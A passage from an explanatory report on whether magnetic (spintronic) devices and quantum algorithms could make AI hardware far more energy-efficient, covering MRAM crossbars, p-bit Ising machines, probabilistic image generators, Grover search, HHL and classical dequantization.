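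Kurebayashi and colleagues report that Samsung's chip performs 405 trillion operations per joule, while Shao and colleagues report 262 trillion. If a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, the chip uses 4.9 or 7.6 femtojoules per synaptic operation. Colossus 2 uses 0.86 picojoules, more than 100 times as much, but it works with 8-bit numbers rather than one-bit numbers. An 8-bit multiplication takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit multiplications, which would use 0.32 to 0.49 picojoules on Samsung's chip. At equal precision, Samsung's chip would therefore be about two or three times as efficient as Colossus 2. Its advantage would be larger for networks that work well with one-bit weights.

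### Twenty thousand junctions, about 160 of them bad

Borders and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Western Digital, made 36 chips of 20,000 junctions each on one wafer. On a typical chip, 99.2 percent of the junctions were good, leaving about 160 defective. Most of the defects were short circuits of 100 to 1,000 ohms. At 100 millivolts, a 500-ohm short passes 200 microamps, as much current as 20 aligned junctions, so one bad cell can overwhelm the current from the rest of its column.

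The test was to recognise handwritten digits, with the images reduced from 28 × 28 pixels to 10 × 10. The network had 100 inputs, 90 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and its 9,900 weights could each be −1, 0 or 1. In software it misclassified 4 percent of the digits. With defects replaced by average junctions, the error rate was 4.3 percent, so ordinary variation between junctions did little harm. With the defects left in, some chips misclassified more than 10 percent of the digits.

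The group recovered most of this loss by retraining the network for each chip with that chip's defects included. The average error fell to 5.2 percent, though this figure excludes three badly damaged chips and assumes no defects in the final layer, where defects made the error far worse. A manufacturer of millions of chips could hardly retrain a network for each one, so the group also trained networks on random patterns of defects. The error of these networks came within 2 percentage points of their own software baseline, but partly because the baseline itself got worse, rising to about 10 percent error when training assumed severe defects.

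The group also added up the currents in software, not on the chips, because applying 100 separate voltages at once would have taken 100 voltage sources. They measured each junction individually and checked that the junctions responded to voltage in a way that makes this valid. The experiment is strong evidence about real junctions and their defects, but it did not measure a working chip's speed or energy use.

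### Larger arrays and digital arithmetic

Researchers at Princeton built a 256-kilobit array in a 22-nanometre process with ordinary commercial MRAM cells. *A Fully Row/Column-Parallel MRAM in-Memory Computing Macro With Memory-Resistance Boosting* (2025) reports that the array sorted small colour pictures into 10 classes with 90.25 percent accuracy and into 100 classes with 71.08 percent. Both results match ideal software, so a magnetic crossbar can keep full accuracy on a task harder than reading digits.

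Other groups avoid analogue errors by reading every junction as a 0 or 1 and using transistors for the arithmetic. Researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen and Xi'an Jiaotong University developed one such chip. According to SUSTech's *New non-volatile digital compute-in-memory chip marks progress in energy-efficient AI computing*, analogue designs have limited precision, scale poorly and are sensitive to changes in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. The digital chip holds 64 kilobits and is made in a 40-nanometre process (Peleg, 2025, *Researchers develop a digital spintronic compute-in-memory macro for energy-efficient artificial intelligence processing*). It ran an image-recognition network at 8-bit precision and a network for physics equations at 16-bit precision.

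Higher precision takes more energy here too. *A lossless and fully parallel spintronic compute-in-memory macro for artificial intelligence chips* (2025) reports 112.3 trillion operations per joule at 4 bits and 7.02 trillion at 16 bits, so four times the precision takes 16 times the energy per operation. If energy also grows with the square of precision between those points, the chip performs about 28 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 0.07 picojoules per synaptic operation. That is 12 times as efficient as Colossus 2, although the chip's figure covers only a small block of memory and arithmetic, while the data centre's covers complete servers.

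In a digital design the magnets only store bits, so other memories placed next to the arithmetic circuits should provide much of the same saving. The arithmetic circuits also take up space. *A Fully-Parallel Digital MRAM Computing-in-Memory Macro* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists large logic overhead among the remaining problems of digital designs and proposes a more compact adding circuit.

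Louis, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *A CMOS+X Spiking Neuron with On-Chip Machine Learning*, cite a much larger magnetic array, an embedded memory with more than eight million junctions, that stored a network's weights and performed the multiplications and additions itself.

### Recognising drones by radio

The radio-frequency network of Ross and colleagues needs no conversion to digital signals between layers, because its neurons are also magnetic. Kurebayashi and colleagues credit it with more than 99 percent accuracy on real drone signals, but that result came from a simulation of the network. The nine junctions that Ross and colleagues built did a much simpler task.

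The simulated network had 256 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. It identified different drones, their controllers and a Wi-Fi router from their radio emissions with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 99.6 percent for ordinary software. Ross and colleagues estimate that such a network would draw 3.4 milliwatts. This equals the projected 0.1 microwatts for each of its 34,048 synapses, so the estimate depends on the same optimistic sensitivity as their figure for energy per operation.

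The paper compares the 3.4 milliwatts with a 45-watt radio receiver that digitises the signals and a graphics chip that draws more than 100 watts, a more than 10,000-fold reduction in power. But so small a network would leave a graphics chip almost idle. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the network's 34,048 multiplications would take only 29 nanojoules. Avoiding the receiver is the more convincing saving, but it applies only where the input already arrives as a radio wave.

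| Hardware | Magnetic cells | Task | Accuracy | Software | How it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung array | 4,096 | Digits | 93% | 95% | Sums on the chip |
| NIST and Western Digital array | 20,000 | Reduced digits | 94.8% after retraining | 96% | Measured junctions, sums in software |
| Princeton array | 262,144 | Pictures in 10 classes | 90.25% | Equal | Sums on the chip |
| Radio network, built | 9 | Two classes of radio signal | 97.7% | 100% | Junctions, with a computer between layers |
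| Radio network, planned | 34,048 synapses | Drone signals | 99.3% | 99.6% | Simulation |

### How many wafers a brain would fill

A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which is 5 billion to 50 billion times as many as the junctions on one of Borders's chips, and 12 million to 120 million times as many as in the array of eight million junctions. The cells needed to match a brain would still take up a manageable area, so size is not the main obstacle.

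TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has published a cell area of about 0.046 square micrometres for its 22-nanometre MRAM process. At that size, 10^15 cells, one per synapse, would cover 46 square metres, or about 650 standard 300-millimetre wafers of 0.071 square metres each. Storing 8 bits per synapse would take eight times as many wafers, or 5,200, and if the other circuits need as much space as the cells, the total is 10,400. A large chip factory can process around 100,000 wafers a month. At an assumed $5,000 per wafer, the wafers for a whole brain's synapses would cost $52 million, far less than a data centre like Colossus 2.

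The area of each memory cell still affects the price of each bit. A round junction 60 nanometres across covers only 6 percent of TSMC's cell, and most of the rest is for the transistor. Chen, Zeng and colleagues explain in *Spintronic Devices for High-density Memory and Neuromorphic Computing* that the transistor must be larger than the junction to supply enough current to switch it. DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, has cells of roughly 0.002 square micrometres, so a wafer holds about 20 times as many DRAM cells as TSMC's cells. Switching the magnet with less current would therefore save area as well as energy.

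Defects and connections look like bigger problems than area. At the defect rate of Borders's chips, 8 × 10^15 cells would include 64 trillion bad ones. Commercial memories have far lower defect rates, and they use spare cells and error correction to handle the defects that remain. But spare cells and error correction suit a memory that reads one word at a time, whereas a crossbar adds up a whole column before any circuit can check a single cell. The machine would also need about 120 billion arrays of 64 kilobits each, with wiring to carry each array's results to the next.

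### What MRAM is sold for

Companies today sell MRAM mostly as memory. Wang and colleagues describe uses in industrial sensors, cars, aerospace and defence, where buyers will pay more for memory that keeps data without power or survives radiation. Inside larger chips, MRAM replaces flash, the usual memory for a device's built-in program. In 2022 Everspin, an American MRAM company, released chips of 8 to 64 megabits for industrial devices. Its 256-megabit chip dates from 2016. Samsung began mass production of a 1-gigabit embedded memory in 2019.

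A one-gigabit MRAM chip holds 134 million 8-bit weights. An H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, stores as much as about 600 of these chips, and storing one brain's weights would take 750,000 to 7.5 million of them. The newer spin-orbit version writes faster but is at a much earlier stage. Wang and colleagues cite a 64-kilobit array from 2025 that switched in about a nanosecond. It was made by a Taiwanese collaboration that included TSMC.

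### Why a cheap device need not make a cheap machine

Suppose that synaptic operations use a fraction f of a machine's energy and a new device divides that energy by s. The machine then uses 1 − f + f/s of its former energy. If f is one tenth, even a device that uses no energy saves only 10 percent. If f is one half, a device that cuts synaptic energy by a factor of 100 reduces the total to 50.5 percent, so the machine becomes about twice as efficient.

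For a crossbar, f can easily be this small. In 2016 Ali Shafiee and colleagues published ISAAC, a design for a neural-network chip built from non-magnetic resistive crossbars. They estimated from the design that the analogue-to-digital converters would use 58 percent of the power in each of the chip's repeated blocks, and the crossbars about 9 percent. The shares would differ for magnetic crossbars.

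Supporters can reasonably reply that crossbars are meant to reduce data movement as well as the energy used for arithmetic. *Experimental demonstration of magnetic tunnel junction-based computational random-access memory* cites an example in which a processor reads three 64-bit numbers from off-chip memory and writes one back. Moving the data takes about 200 times as much energy as the calculation. If the calculation takes one unit of energy, the total is 201 units. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save about half a percent, while eliminating nine tenths of the data movement would cut the total to 21 units, an almost tenfold reduction.

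This gain will be smaller in a data centre if its chips reuse the data they fetch many times. If each transfer served 100 calculations, moving data would use only twice as much energy as arithmetic, and removing nine tenths of that movement would make the machine 2.5 times as efficient. Magnetic crossbars should therefore help most in small devices that serve one user, which reuse weights little, and less in servers that apply the same weights to many requests at once. They also don't remove the traffic between layers, which grows with the network.

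### Training on the chip, or only running the result

Most deep networks learn by backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer, sends the error backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and changes every weight slightly. A crossbar can do the backward step by receiving voltages on its columns and producing currents on its rows. But training this way requires converters on both the rows and the columns, memory for each layer's earlier outputs, and more precision than running a trained network does.

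Researchers usually train the network on graphics chips and then copy the weights to the magnetic chip. Kurebayashi and colleagues point out that the software model never matches the hardware exactly, so training has to include noise or run part of the calculation on the magnetic chip. They think researchers still need to develop algorithms suited to imperfect devices before training can happen entirely on that chip.

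Current attempts are small. Louis and colleagues simulated magnetic neurons that learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their simulation left out thermal fluctuations and differences between devices.

*Infomorphic Computing Enabled by Spintronic Devices Toward Localized and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Teng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that learn without backpropagation, each adjusting its weights from signals it receives directly. During training, a current carries the image and a voltage carries the correct label, and together they set the probability that a junction flips. Ten such neurons learned to classify digits with about 0.5 percent of the computation that backpropagation needs for its updates.

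Teng and colleagues' hardware prototype used a single junction, which took 15.86 picojoules per neuron operation. They report that it was about 400 times as energy-efficient as a graphics chip, and they project a gain of up to a million times for an integrated chip. As with the drone network, a task this small probably leaves the graphics chip mostly idle. They also acknowledge that older local learning rules don't perform competitively in deep networks, and a test on a single layer of ten neurons can't show whether their new rule will do better.

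A useful product may not need to learn. A factory can write a network's weights once, and a phone or camera can then run the network for years, with MRAM keeping the weights while the power is off. Shao and colleagues suggest low-power face authentication as a use for Samsung's chip. Blocks and Files considered the chip highly specialised and unlikely to appear in enterprise computing until such problems became routine there.

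The case for inference alone is weaker for very large models. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill about 120 million arrays of 64 kilobits, and most of them would be idle at any moment while another layer finished. Language models also include a step called attention, which multiplies newly computed numbers by one another. A crossbar helps little with this step because its magnets would have to be rewritten for every new piece of text. In eeNews Europe's *Samsung uses MRAM for AI in-memory computing*, Jung said that his chip's computing had a different purpose from the brain's, though such a network might one day be used to model how synapses connect.

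## Magnetic devices that compute with random switching

Heat can flip a bit stored in a magnetic memory, so designers give the magnet a high energy barrier. Some researchers instead lower the barrier and compute with the random flips. By the retention formula, a junction with a barrier of 14 kT flips about once a millisecond, and one with a barrier of 7 kT flips about once a microsecond. Kurebayashi and colleagues cite experiments in which junctions flipped within nanoseconds.

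A junction of this kind becomes a p-bit, or probabilistic bit, when an input can change its odds of being in each state. *p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic* (2018) describes the p-bit as intermediate between an ordinary bit and a qubit. At any moment it is either 0 or 1, and it works at room temperature.

In *Energy-efficient superparamagnetic Ising machine and its application to traveling salesman problems*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2023) used junctions about 50 nanometres across as p-bits, with a current as the input. At 3.9 microamps, the two magnetic layers in a junction point in opposite directions half the time. According to a curve fitted to the measurements, this share rises to 91 percent at 4.4 microamps and falls to 9 percent at 3.4 microamps.

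### The update rule and a network of three

In a network, the states of the other p-bits set each p-bit's odds. It is convenient to call the two states +1 and −1. P-bit number i first adds up its inputs:

I_i = β × (h_i + J_i1 × m_1 + J_i2 × m_2 + …)

Here m_1, m_2 and so on are the states of its neighbours, J_i1, J_i2 and so on are the weights of the connections, and h_i is a fixed bias. The number β controls how strongly the inputs count against chance. The p-bit then takes its new state:

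m_i = +1 if tanh(I_i) + r is positive, and −1 otherwise

The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and r is a fresh random number in the same range. The chance of +1 is therefore (1 + tanh I_i) ÷ 2. In a magnetic p-bit, the junction's flipping replaces both the random number and the tanh curve.

Suppose we want to divide three people who dislike one another between two rooms, separating as many pairs as possible. A p-bit represents each person, and its value, +1 or −1, represents their room. Every weight is −1, so each p-bit tends to take the opposite value from the others, and there is no bias. The network's energy is minus the sum of J × m × m over the three pairs. It is 3 when everyone shares a room and −1, the minimum, when one person is alone. The table shows three updates with β = 1, starting with everyone in the same room.

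| Update | Input | Chance of +1 | Random number | States afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | +1, +1, +1 | 3 |
| First p-bit | −2 | 1.8% | 0.3 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 |
| Second p-bit | 0 | 50% | −0.5 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| Third p-bit | 2 | 98.2% | 0.1 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 |

If the updates continue, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the state's energy. Six of the eight states have an energy of −1, and the network spends 99.4 percent of its time in them. With β = 0.1 it would spend only 82 percent of its time there. In a larger problem, a low β lets the network escape from mediocre solutions, and slowly raising β makes it settle into a good one. This procedure is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal.

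Connected p-bits have to update one at a time. If all three had updated at once from the starting state, each would have had a 98.2 percent chance of moving, and they would probably have ended up together in the other room. P-bits with no direct connection can safely update at the same time, so a network with few connections runs much faster.

### Problems that suit p-bits

The room problem is a small case of Max-Cut, a standard optimisation problem. Many scheduling and routing problems can also be written as weights and biases whose lowest-energy state gives the answer. Physicists call this form the Ising model, which began as a simple model of magnetism. A machine that searches for its low-energy states is called an Ising machine.

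Some magnetic Ising machines use oscillators instead of p-bits. Kurebayashi and colleagues describe magnetic oscillators that receive a signal at twice their own frequency, which forces each one to swing either in step with a reference or exactly opposite to it. These two phases represent +1 and −1, and the coupled oscillators settle towards low energy without a computer directing each step. Researchers have synchronised up to 100,000 such oscillators but have only simulated and partly demonstrated Ising machines built from them.

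P-bits are also useful for drawing many random samples, as in training a Boltzmann machine, a neural network that follows the update rule above and learns to produce its training examples with high probability. The training program measures how often each pair of units has the same value, first while a training example fixes some of the units and then while the network runs freely. It raises the pair's weight if the values match more often with the example present, and lowers it otherwise. Most of the computation is sampling, which p-bits do naturally. This is the most direct link between random magnets and machine learning, although today's leading AI systems are not Boltzmann machines.

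### From eight junctions to 250

In 2019 researchers at Tohoku and Purdue universities factored integers up to 945 with eight magnetic p-bits. Factoring 35 took only four, because 5 and 7 have three binary digits each and the last digit of an odd number is always 1, which leaves two unknown digits in each factor. The system's energy is lowest when the two factors multiply to 35. *Emerging spintronics phenomena and applications* (2020) reports that the p-bits, whose magnets supplied the randomness, occasionally settled on wrong pairs such as 5 and 5, and that an ordinary microcontroller acted as the synapses by calculating every p-bit's input.

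Si and colleagues connected 80 junctions in the same way and used them to look for the shortest route through a set of cities. For nine cities, the machine found the best route in 95 percent of attempts after 10,000 steps. But nine cities allow only 20,160 different round trips, so a computer could check them all. For 70 cities, which would normally take 4,761 p-bits, the group split the map into groups of fewer than ten cities and joined the results. The final route was 700.71 long, about 4 percent longer than the best possible 675.

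Finding that route took 4.9 million steps, which Si and colleagues say is 100 to 1,000 times fewer than related methods need on an ordinary processor. But at their usual 0.1 milliseconds per step, the search would take about eight minutes, while ordinary software can find the best route through 70 cities in about a second. Their power figure of 0.64 milliwatts is only 8 microwatts per junction, so it probably leaves out the microcontroller.

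Low-barrier junctions are hard to make alike and sensitive to temperature. Yang, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025), in *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine*, therefore used stable junctions of the kind found in MRAM. They sent each junction a current pulse that flips it with a probability that depends on the voltage. Their machine used 444 p-bits to factor 11,970,307 into 3,259 × 3,673. A program that tried every odd number in turn would find the smaller factor after about 1,630 divisions. Like the Santa Barbara group's factoring of 15, the result shows that the method works, but not that it is a good way to factor.

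Yang and colleagues conclude that such machines could be 10 times faster and 10 times more energy-efficient than graphics chips. They projected this from tests with short pulses, whereas the main device tests used 10-microsecond pulses.

### A million p-bits without magnets

The largest demonstration, described by Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, builds its p-bits from ordinary digital circuits instead of magnets. It uses 18 field-programmable gate arrays (reconfigurable chips) and performs 10^12 updates per second. Each weight stays beside the circuit that uses it, and only one-bit states pass between chips, so the design avoids most of the data movement that slows a graphics chip.

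Aadit and colleagues tested the machine on the spin glass, a network whose random positive and negative weights make its lowest-energy state hard to find. At one million p-bits, the machine's solutions improved with each round of updates about as quickly as those of a graphics chip running the whole network undivided. Splitting the network among 18 chips therefore caused little or no loss of quality.

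The group also measured the effect of late data from neighbouring chips, using a smaller machine with 50,653 p-bits. To match an undivided network step for step, the links between chips had to run at about 300 times the p-bits' update rate. When the p-bits updated 500 times faster than in the machine's slower, more accurate mode, it made less progress per step but reached a fairly good solution 410 times sooner and a much better one 62 times sooner. A large probabilistic machine can therefore tolerate slow connections with some loss of quality, which is encouraging for building one from thousands of chips.

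### Chips that turn noise into images

A single Boltzmann machine becomes harder to sample as it gets better at its task. A model of photographs should give low energy to images of aeroplanes and dogs, and high energy to the meaningless images in between. To move from an aeroplane to a dog, the network has to cross this energy barrier, and the chance of doing so falls exponentially with the barrier's height.

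Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, avoid the problem by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), from the American start-up Extropic and MIT, combined the two ideas. They chained together up to eight Boltzmann machines, each of which only has to make a noisy image slightly cleaner. They estimated that a chip built for this could match a graphics chip on small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

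Their main formula multiplies the number of denoising steps, the number of rounds of updates in each step, the number of p-bits and the energy per update. With 8 steps, 250 rounds, a 70 × 70 grid and 2 femtojoules, the result is

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 × 10^-15 = 2 × 10^-8 joules, or 20 nanojoules per image.

The group had built and measured only one part of the hardware in this estimate, the circuit that produces random bits, whose state stops depending on its previous state after about 100 nanoseconds. They calculated the other energy figures from physical models and simulated the network on a graphics chip. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), a news report from outside the group, describes the work as basic research and a commercial chip as years away.

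The energy saving shrinks on harder tasks. For small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues added an ordinary neural network to translate between pictures and p-bits. This network was a tenth the usual size, which they say would cut total energy use roughly tenfold. The 10,000-fold saving applies only to the p-bits' part of the work, and the neural network soon uses most of the energy.

The design in *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) also uses most of its energy outside the core. Circuit simulations put the energy used by its 4,096-unit Ising core at about 111 nanojoules per image. The network that decodes the core's output brings the total to 5.9 microjoules on specialised hardware, so the core accounts for about 2 percent. With the decoder on a graphics chip, an image takes millijoules.

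In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) extended the approach to models resembling transformers, the networks behind chatbots. The company estimates that its approach is more than 100 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia H100. These models use 4-bit weights and only four inputs per output, and a conventional chip handles the operations p-bits can't perform. They also average many random readings to get ordinary numbers. The typical error of an average of n independent readings of +1 or −1 is at most 1/√n, so getting it down to 1/16 can take 256 readings, and 1/100 can take 10,000. Random hardware can therefore save energy when a rough answer is enough, but the extra readings needed for precision quickly use up the saving.

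| System | Task | Energy saving over a graphics chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Optimisation | 10 times | Projection from tests of magnetic junctions |
| Jelinčič and colleagues | Black-and-white clothing | 10,000 times | One measured circuit, models and simulation |
| Jelinčič and colleagues | Small colour photographs | About 10 times | Estimate from the size of the neural network |
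| Extropic | Transformer-like models | Over 100 times | Company estimate |

Extropic's chips get their noise from ordinary transistors, so they don't support the case for spintronics. Jelinčič and colleagues rejected magnetic junctions as not yet scalable because nobody had tightly integrated randomly switching ones with transistors in a commercial process. Researchers are working on this, and *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit* (2026) describes a low-barrier junction combined with transistors on a chip. Magnets are still attractive because, according to Kurebayashi and colleagues, a magnetic p-bit should need about 10,000 times fewer transistors than a high-quality digital random number generator.

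### Power and connections for 86 billion p-bits

Kurebayashi and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 microwatts for a fast magnetic p-bit. A million of them would draw 20 watts, as much as a brain. One for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would draw 86 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^-6 = 1.7 megawatts, not counting connections. Kurebayashi and colleagues also expect a million p-bits with analogue synapses to draw less than 100 watts. At that rate, 86 billion would draw at most 8.6 megawatts, under 1 percent of Colossus 2's power.

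*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) assumes a lower power of 2 microwatts per junction, which would cut the 1.7 megawatts to 170 kilowatts. The paper uses the assumed 2 microwatts per junction in a comparison with a graphics chip, whose power was measured at 283 watts.

Comparisons of power per p-bit also need to account for speed. Carnegie Mellon University reports 17 microwatts per p-bit for a digital design with up to 16,384 p-bits, slightly less than the 20 microwatts estimated for a magnetic p-bit. But the digital design takes 61.6 microseconds for 100 rounds of updates. If each round updates every p-bit, one update uses about 10 picojoules, including the weighted sum. A magnetic p-bit that draws 20 microwatts and flips every nanosecond uses 0.02 picojoules per flip, excluding the weighted sum.

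Neurons fire far less often than once a nanosecond, so a brain-sized machine could keep most of its p-bits switched off at any moment. If each were on for one nanosecond in every millisecond, 86 billion of them would draw 1.7 watts. Kurebayashi and colleagues suggest powering down inactive parts for this reason, though the control circuits would use some of the power saved.

Connections are a bigger obstacle. Each p-bit in the million-p-bit test had six neighbours, and each one on Extropic's Z1 chip has 16, while a neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A designer can imitate a well-connected unit with a chain of p-bits that all copy one another. If each p-bit has 16 connections and uses two for the chain, a chain with 1,000 outside connections needs 72 p-bits. Building one such chain for every neuron in a brain would take about 6 trillion p-bits, which would draw 120 megawatts at 20 microwatts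 each. Si and colleagues warn that adding extra p-bits in this way also makes the answers significantly worse, especially in large problems.

### Why p-bits can't replace qubits

P-bits can reproduce some of what quantum annealers do. Quantum annealers, such as those sold by D-Wave, are special-purpose machines that search for low-energy states of an Ising model. A quantum effect called a transverse field helps their qubits change state. P-bits imitate this effect by running several connected copies of the problem at once. Yang and colleagues used 16 connected copies, and on some Max-Cut problems this was up to 20 times as efficient as running the copies separately. Aadit and colleagues cite work in which probabilistic computers using similar methods approached the lowest energy at a rate that matched or beat a quantum annealer's on the same spin glasses.

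The imitation works because every arrangement of the copies contributes a positive amount to the result, so p-bits can sample the contributions as probabilities. In a general quantum computation, some contributions are negative, which is how wrong answers cancel, but a p-bit can't visit a state with negative probability. A program can instead make the p-bits visit states according to the size of each contribution and count each visit as plus or minus. This leads to the sign problem: when the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, the answer is a tiny difference between two large totals.

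If 50.05 percent of the visits count as plus and 49.95 percent as minus, the average is 0.001. The random error is about 1/√n, so distinguishing that average from zero takes more than a million samples. In hard cases the average shrinks exponentially as the system grows. If it fell by 10 percent with each added qubit, 200 qubits would need about 2 × 10^18 samples. Even if every update of the million-p-bit machine produced a complete sample, 200 qubits would take 23 days and 300 qubits would take 90 million years.

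## What quantum algorithms offer for learning

P-bits can't replace qubits, so the quantum half of the 2012 claim depends on what quantum algorithms can do. De Garis relied on the idea that N qubits compute 2^N things at once. Fifty qubits have 2^50 amplitudes, about 1.1 × 10^15, which is slightly more than the top of Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain. Using each amplitude as a weight would let fifty qubits store one weight for every synapse, but measuring them returns only fifty bits, and the other amplitudes are then lost.

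### Superposition in two and three qubits

Two qubits have four possible readings: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Their joint state gives each reading an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the chance of that reading. If all four amplitudes are 1/2, each reading has a 25 percent chance. Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative. (In general it is a complex number, and the square of its length gives the chance.)

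Suppose a function f equals 1 for one of the four readings and 0 for the others, and we want to find the reading where f is 1. A quantum computer can apply f to all four in a single operation. But if we then measure, we get one reading at random, along with its value of f, which is no better than picking a reading at random on an ordinary computer.

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm improves on this by using negative amplitudes. Suppose the right answer is 10. Applying f flips the sign of its amplitude, so the four amplitudes become 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. Their average is 1/4. The next step replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The wrong answers get 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the right one gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A measurement then gives 10 with certainty after one use of f, while an ordinary program needs 2.25 uses on average.

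With three qubits there are eight readings, and the cancellation is no longer perfect.

| Rounds | Amplitude of the right answer | Amplitude of each wrong answer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

The third round overshoots, so the program has to stop after the second.

Factoring 15 with powers of 4 also depends on cancellation. Three qubits start in an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 7, and the computer finds the remainder when 4^x is divided by 15 for each exponent x. The remainders alternate between 1 and 4, so if we measure the remainder and get 1, only the exponents 0, 2, 4 and 6 are left. The quantum Fourier transform then gives each number y from 0 to 7 a new amplitude, which is the sum of contributions from those four exponents. For y = 2, the contributions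 are equal in size and alternate in sign, so they cancel. For y = 4, they all have the same sign, so they add up.

Only 0 and 4 remain possible, each with a 50 percent chance. A reading of 4, which is half of 8, gives the period of two, but a reading of 0 gives no information about it. Even a perfect version of the Santa Barbara chip would therefore succeed in only half its runs.

### How much factoring and search can gain

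Spiropulu and Neven (2026) estimate in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, so the comparison relies on mathematicians' failure to find one in about fifty years of looking.

Grover's search gives a much smaller, quadratic speed-up. To search N possibilities, it needs about 0.785 × √N calls to f, while an ordinary program needs N/2 on average. For a trillion possibilities, that is 785,000 calls instead of 500 billion. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better if it can only call f and learn its value.

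Slow hardware can easily cancel a quadratic speedup. If each quantum step took a million times as long as a classical one, quantum search would be faster only above about 2.5 trillion possibilities. Quantum search also benefits less from extra machines. Dividing a search among 100 machines makes it 100 times faster on ordinary computers but only 10 times faster on quantum computers.

Xavier Waintal and Miles Stoudenmire have disputed even the quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm. They argue that the comparison is unfair unless the classical computer also receives the circuit that calculates f. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, replied that a classical search for an n-bit string needs on the order of 2^n calls to f. He defended the speedup again in a later post, *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*. Access to the circuit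 does help a classical computer with some functions, so Grover's algorithm is useful only where nobody knows how to exploit the circuit's structure.

Factoring has such a structure, a repeating pattern that a quantum computer can exploit. In *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*, Aaronson (2022) surveyed three decades of research on which problems allow gains of this size. He reports that theorists understand the question well when a program can only call a function, but that their knowledge of complete circuits is "radically incomplete". So nobody can rule out a huge speed-up for learning, but supporters still have to find one. There have been three main attempts.

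### Solving equations with a few qubits

Much of machine learning is linear algebra. To fit a simple rule to data, a program solves equations of the form Ax = b, where A holds the data, b the known answers and x the unknown weights. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum method for solving such equations, now called HHL. The number of steps it takes can grow with the logarithm of the number of unknowns, because each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes available to represent them. Forty qubits have enough amplitudes to represent a trillion numbers.

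The matrix A stretches vectors by different factors in different directions. HHL splits b into parts along those directions, finds each part's stretching factor and divides the part by it. The qubits end up in a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x.

The speed-up assumes that the data are already in the quantum computer. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that loading N bits takes at least about N gates, because each gate has only a fixed number of adjustable settings. Quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device, would save time by running many of these gates at once, but it needs about N extra qubits. Correcting their errors might take about N ordinary processors, which could solve the original problem themselves. A design with few qubits avoids the need for so many processors,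 but it takes about N steps and needs ordinary memory to store the list of gates.

According to Spiropulu and Neven, ordinary training with n examples, about n weights and t passes through the data takes on the order of t × n² steps. A quantum algorithm that Neven helped to develop would take about n + t × log n steps for certain wide and deep networks. For a trillion examples and 100 passes, that is 10^12 steps instead of 10^26. But the algorithm needs quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which they call "aspirational" at large scale, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to make it both fast and tolerant of errors at a reasonable cost.

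The exponential speed-up also depends on the matrix A. If A stretches one direction by a factor of 1 and another by a factor of 0.001, solving the equations magnifies the component in the second direction a thousand times more than the component in the first. The ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is called the condition number, and the best quantum methods take a number of steps proportional to it. If the condition number grows in proportion to N, the exponential speed-up disappears.

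The answer is also hard to read out, because the trillion weights in x are stored as amplitudes of 40 qubits and each run gives at most 40 bits. Extracting all the weights would take on the order of a trillion runs, so HHL is useful mainly for questions with short answers, such as the total heat given off by part of an electrical network.

The fourth difficulty came from better classical algorithms. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a fast classical method for recommending products to users, a task on which a quantum algorithm had seemed exponentially faster. Aaronson announced the result in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. Tang noticed that the data structure used by the quantum algorithm would also help a classical computer, by letting it pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares.

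We can see why this helps by multiplying two long lists of numbers, x and y, entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the squares in each list add up to 1. If we pick entry i with probability x_i² and record y_i/x_i, the average is the sum of x_i² × y_i/x_i, which equals the sum of x_i × y_i. The typical error after n picks is at most 1/√n, so 10,000 picks give an error of about 0.01, whether the lists have a thousand entries or a trillion.

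Tang and others extended the approach to other learning tasks, including principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. Zhao and colleagues report that this work has reduced many exponential quantum advantages to polynomial ones. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-advantage" for a quantum advantage that disappears once someone finds a clever classical method.

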